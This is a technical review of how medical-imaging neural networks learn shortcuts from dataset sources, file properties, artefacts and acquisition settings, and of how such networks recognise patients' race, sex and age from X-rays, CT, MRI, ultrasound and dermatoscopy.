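If one source supplies every diseased image in a benchmark and another supplies every healthy one, a model can get a perfect score on internal test data by recognising the source. In the log-odds formula, disease rates of 100% and 0% make the prior infinite, so no finding in the lungs could outweigh it. Researchers built many COVID-19 benchmarks this way in 2020, combining new images of infected patients with X-ray collections from before the pandemic. A dataset with a single name can have a milder form of this problem if its compilers merged collections with different disease rates.

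### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built a dataset in the usual way, with positive and negative images from different sources, to see what a model would learn from it. The 408 positive X-rays came from a public GitHub collection gathered from websites and figures in papers. The negatives were the 112,120 X-rays of ChestX-ray14, all from the NIH. A standard network did very well on held-out images from these two collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

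The researchers also trained a network on the Spanish images, expecting fewer false cues because one research team in the region had published both classes. This network also failed on outside images, and its two classes still came from different sources. The negative images were from PadChest, which comes from one hospital and ends in 2017. The positive images were from BIMCV-COVID-19+, which covers 11 hospitals between February and April 2020, according to *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets* (Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues, 2020).

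DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for these failures. Simpler models did no better, and counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 didn't close the gap. They also swapped the left/right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This raised the network's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85 for the negative image (multiplying the odds by about a million) and lowered them by 5.63 for the positive one. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. This is direct evidence that the network used the markers, although one pair of images isn't enough to tell how often they determined the result.

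Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the X-ray view on outside images, and patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in the American and Spanish data. The researchers' conclusion that only a minority of the performance came from signs of COVID-19 is plausible. However, they did not measure how much of the half that remained on outside images came from shortcuts, and ordinary differences between machines may explain part of the drop.

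In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* (2021), Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues found an even larger drop, although they had cropped the images to the lungs to remove most of the text. They trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia, using COVID-19 images from Hannover in Germany and pneumonia images from the NIH. Its AUC was 1.00 on held-out images from those two sources and 0.38 on images from sources not used in training.

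A network that had merely failed to learn the disease should score about 0.5. A score of 0.38 makes sense if the new pneumonia images happened to look more like the Hannover images than the new COVID-19 images did. When both classes came from the Valencia region, the AUC was 0.96 on sources seen in training and 0.63 on unseen ones.

Ben Ahmed and colleagues then trained the first network further on 80 COVID-19 images from Spain and 80 pneumonia images from Stanford. Its accuracy on those sources improved, and they thought it might have learned to ignore source differences. But each new source again supplied only one class, so the network could have improved by learning to recognise two more sources.

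### From a balanced dataset to a fully confounded one

Many COVID-19 benchmarks used children from a hospital in Guangzhou, China, as their negative cases. The children were one to five years old, whereas the youngest patient in the GitHub collection was 20, so a network could separate the classes by ribcage size.

In *The effect of dataset confounding on predictions of deep neural networks for medical imaging*, Garcia Santa Cruz, Husch and Hertel used the Guangzhou children to measure how accuracy changes as the link between source and label gets stronger. They trained networks to detect pneumonia on mixtures of these children and adults from the RSNA dataset. In the balanced training set, half of the pneumonia cases and half of the controls were children. In the others, 85%, 95% or 100% of the pneumonia cases came from one source and the same share of the controls from the other. The researchers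 trained on both versions of each mixture, with either the children or the adults supplying most or all of the pneumonia cases, then tested on a balanced set. For each combination of source and label, the table gives the share of images that the network classified correctly when that combination was rare or missing in training.

| Share of each class from its main source | Children with pneumonia | Children without | Adults with pneumonia | Adults without |
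| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% (balanced) | 88% | 97% | 75% | 66% |
| 85% | 77% | 94% | 4% | 23% |
| 95% | 59% | 86% | 1% | 2% |
| 100% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

(The paper's tables appear to number the two versions of each mixture in opposite orders. These figures follow the reading that fits the results.)

With complete confounding, the networks classified practically every image by its source, and the AUC among children fell to about 0.8, from 0.99 with balanced data. At 95% confounding, which left a few exceptions in the training data, the AUC among children was still 0.98, so the network could still rank their images by disease even though the source moved many of the scores across the cut-off. Pneumonia in adults was harder to detect even with balanced data, and the AUC fell from 0.77 to about 0.69 at 95% confounding and 0.55 at 100%.

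When the classes come from entirely separate sources, the training data can't show which differences between them are signs of disease. Janizek, who co-wrote the COVID-19 study, said in a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that techniques for reducing the association between source and class do not work when that association is perfect.

### COVID-19 on CT

The COVID-CT dataset has 349 images with COVID-19 and 397 without. Its compilers extracted many of the images from the PDFs of papers and took others from existing image collections. An earlier study had reported 96.2% accuracy on the dataset, averaged over five random splits. Altaf, Islam and Akhtar (2021), in *Resetting the baseline*, repeated that experiment with the same network and settings, but sorted the files by name and used each fifth of the list in turn as the test set. Images from the same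 paper have similar names, so this kept most of them together. Accuracy fell to 75.9%. Across 14 networks, the drop was 14 to 26 percentage points.

Altaf and colleagues also say that people with no medical expertise could classify the images correctly, but the evidence is thin. One participant, who didn't know the pictures were CT scans, matched a few test images to similar training images, and the matched images had the same labels.

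Two of their other experiments are more informative. One network, ResNet-101, was 94.7% accurate when every test image had a lookalike in the training set, but 80.0% accurate when only half did. If it did equally well on the images with lookalikes both times, it classified only about 65% of the others correctly. The 349 positive images come from 216 people, so some lookalikes may show the same patient. These experiments therefore can't separate recognising a source from recognising a patient.

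Averaging all the images in each class makes the differences between the classes visible. Horry, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models*, found that the corners of the average COVID-CT image were black for negative cases and light grey for positive ones. They also examined COVIDNet-CT-2A, an earlier release of the COVIDx CT-3 benchmark. Its compilers had taken positive images from a Moscow collection and negative images from COVID-CT, among other sources.

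Horry and colleagues trained a network on COVIDNet-CT-2A after removing the images that came from those two collections. The network was 98.9% accurate on held-out images, but 75.7% accurate on a Brazilian dataset, 50.0% on an Iranian one and 38.7% on COVID-CT. In the Iranian data, it labelled 98% of both the infected and the uninfected patients as having COVID-19. Brightness correction and a different first layer raised accuracy on the Brazilian images to 84.4%, so the network had probably learned something about the disease from the training data.

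The Iranian images all came from one scanner at one hospital. A network trained and tested on them was only 80% accurate. The dataset was much smaller, which may explain part of the lower score, but the network also couldn't use differences between scanners to tell the classes apart.

### Reading the label from a mammogram's file

In *Label leakage through file headers* (2026), Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi looked for label leakage in six mammography datasets. They used *source-only controls*, classifiers that receive only information that should not reveal the diagnosis. If such a classifier can predict the label, a diagnostic network could get a high score on the same data without detecting disease. All three work for Qanary, which develops mammography software, and two are named on a pending patent application related to these checks.

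| Control | What the classifier receives | Effect of a high score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometry | Image width, height, megapixels and aspect ratio | Stop |
| Texture | Four overall measures of sharpness and contrast, after resizing | Stop |
| Batch | The name of the sub-collection | Stop |
| Identifier order | The serial number in the patient's identifier | Stop |
| Single covariate | One patient characteristic, such as age | None, reported as context |

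Each control uses the same classifier, an ensemble of decision trees with default settings. If the AUC of a stop control exceeds 0.60, researchers should investigate the dataset before training a diagnostic model. Age can't trigger a stop because breast cancer is more common in older women.

The limit of 0.60 is a practical choice, not a significance test. For controls that scored near chance, the standard deviation between repeated splits was at most 0.022, so 0.60 is well outside random variation. It is also low enough to catch fairly small differences between the classes.

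| Dataset | Control | AUC | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KAU-BCMD, researchers' copy | Geometry | 1.0000 | Fail |
| KAU-BCMD, public copy | Geometry | 0.979 | Fail |
| KAU-BCMD, public copy | Texture | 0.847 | Fail |
| CMMD | Geometry | 0.500 | Pass |
| CMMD | Texture | 0.628 | Fail |
| CMMD | Batch | 0.7753 | Fail |
| CMMD, first part only | Geometry | 0.500 | Pass |
| CMMD, first part only | Texture | 0.581 | Pass |
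| CMMD, first part only | Identifier order | 0.9926 | Fail |
| CBIS-DDSM | Geometry | 0.654 | Fail |
| CBIS-DDSM | Identifier order | 0.540 | Pass |
| VinDr-Mammo, 60% of images | Geometry | 0.573 | Pass |
| INbreast | Geometry | 0.486 | Pass |
| M-SYNTH, simulated images | Image statistics | 0.507 | Pass |
| M-SYNTH, simulated images | Metadata | 0.500 | Pass |

KAU-BCMD comes from King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia. The 1,865 images that radiologists graded as normal have only three sizes, and none of the 126 graded as suspicious has any of those sizes, so a list of sizes would separate the two classes perfectly. The classifier's AUC on the public copy is slightly below 1 because of one patient, whose four suspicious images are 1,282 pixels wide. That width is between the usual width of the suspicious images (1,267) and one of the widths of the normal images (1,284), so the classifier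 gets these four wrong if no training image has that width.

Resizing all the images to 224 × 224 pixels did not solve the problem, since texture alone still gave an AUC of 0.847. Toufah and colleagues suggest that files with different histories keep different sharpness and compression traces after resizing. They did not test this, and texture may contain some diagnostic information, for example about breast density. The geometry result is harder to attribute to diagnostic information because both classes show whole breasts in the same views.

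The leak in CMMD comes from the different cancer rates in its two parts. About 51% of the breasts in D1 have cancer, compared with 98% in D2. D2 contains 57% of the malignant cases but only 2% of the benign ones, so predicting malignancy only from which part a case belongs to gives an AUC of 0.7753. The geometry control could not detect this because every image has the same dimensions.

After finding this leak, the researchers kept only D1, which passed the geometry and texture controls. They later tested the serial number too, and it predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.9926. The cases are listed in long runs with the same diagnosis. The fifth, sixth and seventh tenths of the list contain no cancers, and the ninth contains only cancers.

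A network that receives only pixels isn't given the serial number, so this order could help it only if the appearance of the images also changes along the list, perhaps because the hospital collected the cases at different times. The researchers did not test whether the appearance changes. The order matters more directly when someone splits the data by list position or includes the identifier in a model's inputs.

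The evidence against CBIS-DDSM is much weaker. Its images are scanned films in 2,448 different sizes, and some sizes occur in both classes. Image size here may partly reflect breast size. Whether the dataset passes also depends on how the researchers split the data. The scores averaged 0.635 for masses and 0.688 for calcifications over 20 random splits, but they were 0.588 and 0.563 on the official splits, both of which would pass. The calcification test set in the researchers' copy had only 37 images.

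Toufah and colleagues disclose which decisions they made after seeing results. Before testing CMMD, they had fixed the 0.60 limit and the geometry, texture and age controls in an internal document rather than a public registry. They ran the first KAU-BCMD tests before they had a protocol, and those tests prompted them to write one. They made the batch control a stop rule after finding the problem in CMMD, added identifier order after D1 had passed, and decided to judge CBIS-DDSM by the average over 20 splits after seeing the results. This casts little doubt on the KAU-BCMD and CMMD results, which are far above any reasonable limit, but CBIS-DDSM would pass with a limit of 0.70.

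Passing the controls does not prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts. D1 passed both planned stop controls, then failed almost completely on one that nobody had anticipated. INbreast and VinDr-Mammo passed the geometry control, the only one the researchers ran on them, and VinDr-Mammo would have failed with a limit of 0.55. A failure shows that shortcuts are available but not how much they raise scores, because the researchers did not train a diagnostic network with and without the leaks.

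### Rulers, ink and dark borders in skin images

ISIC 2019 combines three collections that differ in image size and in their mix of lesions. In HAM10000, 1,113 of the 10,015 images (11%) show melanoma. The whole ISIC 2019 training set has 4,522 melanomas among 25,331 images, so the rate in the other two collections together is 22%. A classifier given only whether an image comes from HAM10000 would detect melanoma with an AUC of 0.59. It would detect ordinary moles, which make up 67% of HAM10000 and 40% of the rest, with an AUC of 0.63. Source alone is therefore a modest cue here, far weaker than in the COVID-19 datasets.

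The images also contain visible artefacts. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, found dark borders in 9,187 ISIC 2019 training images (36%), rulers in 3,445 (14%) and surgical ink in 621 (2%). They did not break these counts down by collection or diagnosis, so readers can't tell from them whether the artefacts predict melanoma. The dark borders probably help identify the source, since many of the Barcelona images have them.

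Ink and rulers are more closely connected to the individual patient, because a doctor may draw on the skin around a lesion before removing it, or measure one that looks worrying. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Winkler and colleagues in which adding skin markings to dermatoscopic images could reverse a network's diagnosis. But ink appears in only 2% of the images in ISIC 2019, so it can't account for much of the average score on that benchmark.

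### Callipers and merged datasets in ultrasound

Ultrasound operators often measure a lump with on-screen callipers, which appear in the saved image as small crosses joined by a dotted line. A normal breast usually has nothing to measure, so callipers can reveal that someone has already found a lesion. Text on the screen can also name the finding or identify the machine.

Riedenauer, Kienzle and colleagues (2026) combined 19 public datasets in *A Multi-Source Ultrasound Benchmark Revealing the Limits of Contemporary Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* and inspected every image by hand. They cropped black borders and removed callipers, mouse cursors and parts of the machine's display where they could. They did not compare scores before and after this cleaning, so its benefit is unknown. Their benchmark includes 131 of the 133 normal images in BUSI, the breast dataset from Cairo, but only 512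 of its 647 images with lesions. Duplicates, or callipers that were too hard to remove, might explain why so many more lesion images are missing.

The combined benchmark also has a confounded class. All 1,349 thyroid images with nodules come from one dataset, while the normal thyroid images come from two others. A network could therefore classify a thyroid image as normal or not by recognising its dataset. Riedenauer and colleagues avoid this by having models mark the nodule instead. Every pixel in an image comes from the same source, so recognising the source doesn't help to locate the nodule.

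In lung ultrasound datasets gathered from the web, an image's source may reveal its class, and many images may be near-duplicates. For *POCOVID-Net* (2020), Born and colleagues took 1,103 images from 64 videos of COVID-19, bacterial pneumonia and healthy lungs, collected from various online sources. If a website supplied mostly one diagnosis, its logo, machine or cropping could identify the class. Even if every website supplied all three classes, splitting the images randomly would put nearly identical frames of the same video in the training and test sets.

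### Why duplicates and chest drains need different remedies

Splitting the data by patient remedies duplication, but it requires knowing which images belong to the same person. In the COVIDx X-ray benchmark, Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues found two records with different patient numbers that describe a 28-year-old man with a temperature of 39.1 °C in almost identical words. CBIS-DDSM has official splits for masses and for calcifications, and neither puts any patient in both the training and test sets. But Toufah and colleagues found that combining the two splits puts 31 patients in both sets.

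Removing duplicates does not remove a source leak. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) studied a popular brain tumour benchmark of magnetic resonance images. Almost 29% of its test images had a near-copy in the training set. Removing these changed the networks' average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies in each class) by less than one percentage point. A classifier given only file properties, such as image size and compression settings, distinguished tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 95.9%.

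The stable score doesn't prove that patient overlap is harmless, because removing near-copies leaves other images of the same people. Among the test images that Vangala and colleagues could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from someone who was also in the training set. Chest X-rays look so similar that a common method for detecting duplicates flagged 93% of the test images in a dataset that had no duplicates, so the researchers had to compare the images pixel by pixel.

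Chest drains are a different problem because doctors insert them after diagnosing a collapsed lung. Collecting patients with and without collapsed lungs from the same hospital would remove the confounding by source, but the treated patients would still have drains. Splitting the data by patient or testing at another hospital that uses drains wouldn't solve this either.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues trained a network on CheXpert images and tested it separately on collapsed lungs with and without drains. On CheXpert, the AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. On NIH images, it was 0.81 with drains and 0.66 without.

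None of the patients without a collapsed lung in these tests had a drain, so the results don't show whether the network would raise a false alarm when a drain was still in place after successful treatment. A test of this needs images of all four combinations of drain and disease, which Kina and Petersen included in equal numbers. It also needs drain labels, which CheXpert lacks. Kina and Petersen trained a separate network to label the drains and kept only the X-rays it labelled with the most confidence. That network had an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 test images.

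## What images reveal about sex, age and race, and how much of it is acquisition

Networks can recognise patients' sex, age and race from medical images, as well as the hospital and machine. This *demographic encoding* may come from the body or from acquisition, if a hospital tends to image different groups on different machines, in different views or with different settings. Radiologists have long assumed that they can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray, so researchers have argued most about how networks recognise race.

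### Race in X-rays, CT scans and mammograms

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict patients' self-reported race. For chest X-rays they used MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a private collection from Emory University, and the networks distinguished Asian, Black and white patients. The CT and mammogram networks distinguished only Black from white patients. The researchers trained the CT network on scans from 512 participants in NLST, the American lung screening trial, and the mammogram network on Emory images.

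| Images | AUC, same collection | AUC, another collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays | 0.97–0.99 | 0.91–0.98 |
| Chest CT | 0.96 | 0.87 (Emory), 0.90 (Stanford) |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | Not tested |

The paper's abstract reports 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for CT and 0.81 for mammograms "under external validation conditions", but the top of each range and the only mammogram figure come from internal tests. The X-ray result is still very strong on external images. The CT result is less certain because the Stanford set included only 23 Black patients.

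### What the tests could rule out

Gichoya and colleagues then checked whether simpler information could explain these scores. They trained classifiers on patient records instead of images.

| What the classifier receives | Collection | AUC for race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body-mass index | CheXpert | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | MIMIC-CXR | 0.61 |
| Disease labels | CheXpert | 0.57 |
| Breast density | Emory mammograms | 0.54 |
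| Breast density and age | Emory mammograms | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | Emory X-rays | 0.65 |

These scores show that the recorded variables predict race poorly, but an image contains much more detail than the records. Two people with the same body-mass index can have very different amounts of muscle and fat around the chest, and a label for an enlarged heart doesn't give the heart's size.

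Many weak cues could also add up. If the cues are independent and each follows bell curves of equal width in the two groups, it would take about 55 cues with an AUC of 0.60 each, or about 24 with an AUC of 0.65 each, to reach a combined AUC of 0.97. A network that processes a whole X-ray could conceivably use that many, but a short list of weak cues would not be enough.

The evidence is mixed on whether the network identifies race through disease. On X-rays with no finding, its AUC for identifying Black patients was still about 0.94. However, Gichoya and colleagues list an AUC of only 0.75 after training on a subset with equal disease distributions, a result the article's text doesn't discuss. Equalising the diseases probably meant discarding many images, so a smaller training set could explain the drop.

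None of the variables in the table describes how the images were taken. Other experiments address that more directly, and *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, gives more of the figures. The researchers divided each MIMIC-CXR image into nine squares and blanked one before training. The AUC for white patients stayed at 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square they removed, so the network didn't depend on a marker or text in any one place. With only one square from the top row, the AUC was still 0.87 or 0.88.

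This doesn't rule out noise texture or contrast, because both are present in every square. Shrinking the images to 32 × 32 pixels lowered the AUC to between 0.78 and 0.79. Shrinking removes most fine noise but keeps the overall brightness and framing.

They also tested a network on images of only the lungs (AUC 0.68 to 0.74) and of everything except the lungs (0.85 to 0.87). More of the information seems to lie outside the lungs, although the network had trained on whole X-rays and may have performed worse because of the unfamiliar black areas. *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, a study of heart MRI, similarly found that networks recognised race mostly from areas outside the heart, such as fat under the skin and image artefacts.

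Testing at other hospitals makes it unlikely that the X-ray network depended on one hospital's text, compression or machines. Gichoya and colleagues report, in one sentence without figures, that their results held when they trained on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital. They also argue that all MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert patients had their X-rays taken in the same places and by the same processes, "presumably independently of race".

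That assumption is doubtful, because MIMIC-CXR mixes bedside and standard X-rays. If Black and white patients differ in how often they have a bedside X-ray, the view gives some information about race. Testing on X-rays from another hospital wouldn't expose this if that hospital had the same pattern.

### View and image processing

Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (Nature Communications, 2024) examines this possibility in two chest X-ray datasets. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) reports that Lotter identified view position as a major contributor to race recognition. Lotter also found that reducing the effect of acquisition factors lowered underdiagnosis bias, in which a model labels ill patients as healthy more often in some groups than in others.

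View could affect diagnosis as well as race recognition because a model may give systematically lower disease scores to images taken in one view. With one cut-off for all images, the model would then miss a larger share of ill patients in whichever group had that view more often. Correcting the scores for view could narrow this difference between groups without using anyone's race.

View can contribute to race recognition, but it can't account for most of Gichoya and colleagues' result by itself. A cue that is either present or absent gives an AUC of 0.5 plus half the difference in how often it appears in the two groups. If 50% of one group's X-rays and 30% of the other's were taken at the bedside, view alone would give an AUC of 0.60. To reach 0.97, the difference would have to be 94 percentage points.

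### Grey levels, and a single type of machine

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested how much information about race remains without any anatomy. They reduced each X-ray to a histogram, the share of its pixels at each grey level, using 298,827 frontal images from MIMIC-CXR and from university hospitals in Indianapolis, Atlanta and Minneapolis. Their main result is an AUC of 0.772 for distinguishing Black patients from everyone else.

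That figure is probably a misprint. The same model's accuracy is listed as 68.5%, worse than the 75% it would get by always predicting "not Black". The other three models listed for the pooled data have accuracies of 75% to 77% and AUCs of 0.68 to 0.70. If the paper swapped this model's accuracy and AUC, the correct AUC is 0.685, which is in line with the other three.

Even this score probably includes a source effect. The corresponding AUC was 0.600 on MIMIC-CXR alone and 0.658 on the other hospitals together. Black patients account for 18% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 40% of the rest, so a classifier that used only whether an image came from MIMIC-CXR would have an AUC of 0.63. The pixel-shuffling test by Dack and Dai showed that brightness alone can help identify a dataset.

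The histograms also retain some information about the body, because more soft tissue absorbs more of the beam and so changes the grey levels. Predicting race from a histogram therefore does not show that acquisition is responsible, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge.

Their more informative experiment used whole images from one model of X-ray machine at Emory, the Carestream DRX-Revolution. They fixed the tube voltage, which affects the contrast between bone and soft tissue, and kept exposure, which affects graininess, within a narrow range. A network trained on these images recognised Black patients with an AUC of 0.99, the same as without the restrictions. The DRX-Revolution is mobile, so radiographers presumably took nearly all these images at the bedside in the same view.

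This is strong evidence that a network can recognise race without differences in machine model, voltage or view, but networks may still use these differences when they are available. Two machines of the same model can also produce slightly different images, as the phantom study found in CT, and patients in different wards may have been imaged on different machines.

Fixing the settings had an erratic effect on the histogram models. The AUC rose from 0.668 to 0.752 when Burns and colleagues fixed the voltage, but fell to 0.398, below chance, when they also restricted exposure. They trained each network only once, so these changes may reflect unstable training. When they further restricted the data to male inpatients aged 60 to 80, the AUC was 0.671. These results give little support to the idea that exposure settings explain the histogram signal.

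### What remains in a disease model

All the networks above were trained specifically to predict race. Sutariya and Petersen measured how much information about race remains in a network trained to diagnose disease. They trained a network on 11 disease labels in MIMIC-CXR, using one frontal image per patient. They then replaced the last layer with a new one and, keeping the other layers frozen, trained it to distinguish Asian, Black, Hispanic and white patients. They tested the result on held-out MIMIC-CXR images and on CheXpert.

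They repeated this with three kinds of preprocessing. Masking blacks out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them. Cropping cuts the image to a rectangle containing both lungs. CLAHE adjusts contrast separately in small regions of the image.

| Preprocessing | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Disease AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Disease AUC, CheXpert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
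| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

The race AUC of 0.64 is compatible with Gichoya and colleagues' 0.97 because the two figures measure different things. A network trained entirely on race can use any sign of race in the image, so its AUC indicates how much information the image contains. Training on disease doesn't reward keeping signs of race that don't help with diagnosis, and a new last layer added to the frozen network can use only what its features retain in an accessible form. A low AUC from frozen features therefore doesn't show that the image lacks the information.

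Banerjee and colleagues ran a similar test with frozen features and obtained much higher AUCs on MIMIC-CXR, from 0.80 for Asian patients to 0.86 for Black patients. Several differences between the studies may explain the gap. Sutariya and Petersen included Hispanic patients, who can be of any race and were left out of the earlier study, and balanced diseases across the groups in their test set. They also had far fewer training images because they kept one per patient. Banerjee and colleagues describe their split for this experiment only as random, so any overlap in patients between the training and test sets may have raised their scores.

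Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in the features of a disease model as in those of a network trained on ordinary photographs and never on X-rays. General image features can therefore reveal race even if disease training did not encourage it. The finding does not establish whether a model uses this information or whether doing so causes performance gaps.

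Sutariya and Petersen conclude that cropping can reduce racial encoding while preserving diagnostic accuracy. On CheXpert, cropping lowered the race AUC from 0.623 to 0.593 and had little effect on diagnostic accuracy, whereas masking lowered both. But neither method had much effect on race recognition in MIMIC-CXR, so the altered images still contained racial information.

The drop on CheXpert may simply reflect a last layer that was trained on data from Boston and transferred less well to data from Stanford. Training a new last layer on CheXpert features would show whether those features contain less information about race.

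### Separating anatomy from contrast in brain MRI

Another approach is to divide an image into two parts, one for anatomy and one for acquisition, and see which part predicts the patient's group. Avci, Achara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Sources of Demographic Predictability in Brain MRI*, did this with three public datasets. The method is a useful example, but the results may not carry over to the five modalities covered here, partly because MRI settings change the contrast between tissues more than X-ray settings do.

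Avci and colleagues used one network, trained to match scans with their recorded settings, to produce a list of numbers describing each scan's contrast. A second network produced an image that keeps the brain's shape and suppresses contrast. They then trained separate models to predict race (Black or white) from the full scan, from the anatomy image and from the contrast numbers. The table gives balanced accuracy, where chance is 0.50.

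| Trained on | Tested on | Full scan | Anatomy | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASIS | OASIS | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| OASIS | HCP | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| OASIS | ADNI | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| HCP | HCP | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| HCP | OASIS | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| HCP | ADNI | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| ADNI | ADNI | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| ADNI | OASIS | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| ADNI | HCP | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

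Anatomy predicted race in every test, while accuracy from contrast usually fell to or near chance on another dataset. Sex followed a similar pattern. With all three datasets pooled, balanced accuracy for sex was 0.96 from the full scan, 0.96 from anatomy and 0.78 from contrast. This supports the researchers' conclusion that most of the demographic signal in these scans is anatomical. The individual ADNI figures are less reliable because the dataset has only 84 Black participants.

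The separation was incomplete. A simple classifier could still identify which of 15 groups of scanners and settings an anatomy image came from with a balanced accuracy of 42.5%, compared with 6.7% by chance. The contrast numbers also predicted the volume inside the skull quite well. Avci and colleagues attribute much of this to correlations between settings and patients, since the recorded settings alone predicted the volume nearly as well. Some of the apparent anatomical signal may therefore come from acquisition, and some of the apparent acquisition signal may come from anatomy.

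A classifier trained on the contrast part of HCP images also predicted race in OASIS with a balanced accuracy of 0.70, about as well as one trained on the contrast part of OASIS images. So a signal in the contrast part can sometimes carry over to another dataset, either because the datasets were acquired in similar ways or because the contrast part contains some anatomical information.

### CT, ultrasound and dermatoscopy

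Sex is very easy to recover from CT features that were not trained for that purpose. In *Towards Fair Medical AI*, Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) trained linear models on the 1,408 numbers that a general-purpose CT network produces for each NLST scan. The AUC for sex was 0.999, and the average error for age was 2.7 years. The small age error is partly due to the narrow age range, since participants were between 55 and 74. If their ages were evenly spread, always guessing the midpoint would give an average error of about five years.

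Zheng and colleagues didn't test race or control for acquisition. Sex and age have visible anatomical signs on a chest scan, so acquisition probably contributed little to those results. That is less clear for Gichoya and colleagues' CT result. If Black and white NLST participants mostly went to different centres, the network could have used scanner differences to predict race. This might partly explain the lower AUC on outside scans.

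Ultrasound gives a very different result for race. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on heart ultrasound videos from Stanford and tested them there and at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles.

| Prediction | Stanford | Cedars-Sinai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, AUC | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Age, average error | 7.4 years | 9.3 years |
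| Black or not, AUC | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Asian or not, AUC | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| White or not, AUC | 0.71 | 0.63 |

The researchers also chose training sets in which sex or age was linked to race. Without such a link, their network distinguished white from non-white patients only slightly better than chance. When nearly all the white patients were men and nearly all the others were women, its AUC for race rose to about that of a network trained to recognise sex. Linking age to race had a similar effect. Across these experiments, the AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85.

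This shows how a network can appear to recognise race by recognising something else. But the test patients must have had a similar imbalance to produce the high scores. Among the actual Cedars-Sinai patients, 58.5% of white patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, so sex alone would distinguish the two groups with an AUC of only 0.52. Matching the real data for sex lowered the AUC for white patients only from 0.59 to 0.57.

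Illness is a more plausible explanation there. A model given only the patients' other diagnoses, such as diabetes and kidney disease, distinguished white from non-white patients with an AUC of 0.62, and many of those conditions affect the heart's appearance. Duffy and colleagues could not remove every such difference. Their results also concern the heart, so they are weak evidence about breast ultrasound.

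In dermatoscopy, skin tone is visible around the lesion, and the difficulty is measuring it. A common measure is the individual typology angle:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is the skin's lightness in the image, from 0 to 100, and b* measures how yellow it is. A larger angle means lighter skin. On one common scale, skin between 28° and 41° is "intermediate" and skin between 10° and 28° is "tan".

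Small changes in a device's exposure or lighting can move a patient from one skin-tone category to another. Skin with L* = 60 and b* = 18 has an angle of 29° and counts as intermediate. If a slightly darker exposure lowers L* to 57, the angle falls to 21° and the same skin counts as tan. If L* stays at 60 but warmer lighting raises b* to 22, the angle is 24°, which also counts as tan. Two clinics with identical patients could therefore seem to treat people with different skin tones.

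A test of demographic encoding is circular if the skin tone label is calculated from the image. A network that predicts the label well may only have learned to repeat that calculation, including any error from the lighting. An independent measurement of the patient's skin would avoid this, but ISIC 2019 has no recorded skin tones.

### When the prediction works at another hospital

If a network can recognise race in images from a hospital outside its training data, it must be using something the hospitals have in common. Text, compression and other details peculiar to the training hospital are therefore unlikely explanations. The common factor may not be anatomical, though, because hospitals can share equipment and habits of care. Stanford and Cedars-Sinai, for example, mostly used the same model of ultrasound machine.

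If 70% of one group's X-rays and 40% of another's are taken at the bedside at each of two hospitals, a classifier that recognises only the bedside view would have an AUC of 0.65 at both. Testing a classifier from the first hospital at the second would then seem to confirm that it had learned something about the patients. At a third hospital, where both groups have bedside X-rays equally often, its AUC would be 0.50. If the two groups' percentages were reversed there, its AUC would be 0.35.

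Hospitals have shared imaging habits that treated patients differently because of their race. Until the late 1960s, according to Harvard Medicine magazine, American X-ray operators learned to give Black patients higher doses of radiation than white patients. The practice became widely known during congressional hearings in 1968, and federal investigators found no scientific basis for it. A network trained on X-rays from one hospital of that period might have recognised race in another hospital's X-rays partly from the exposure.

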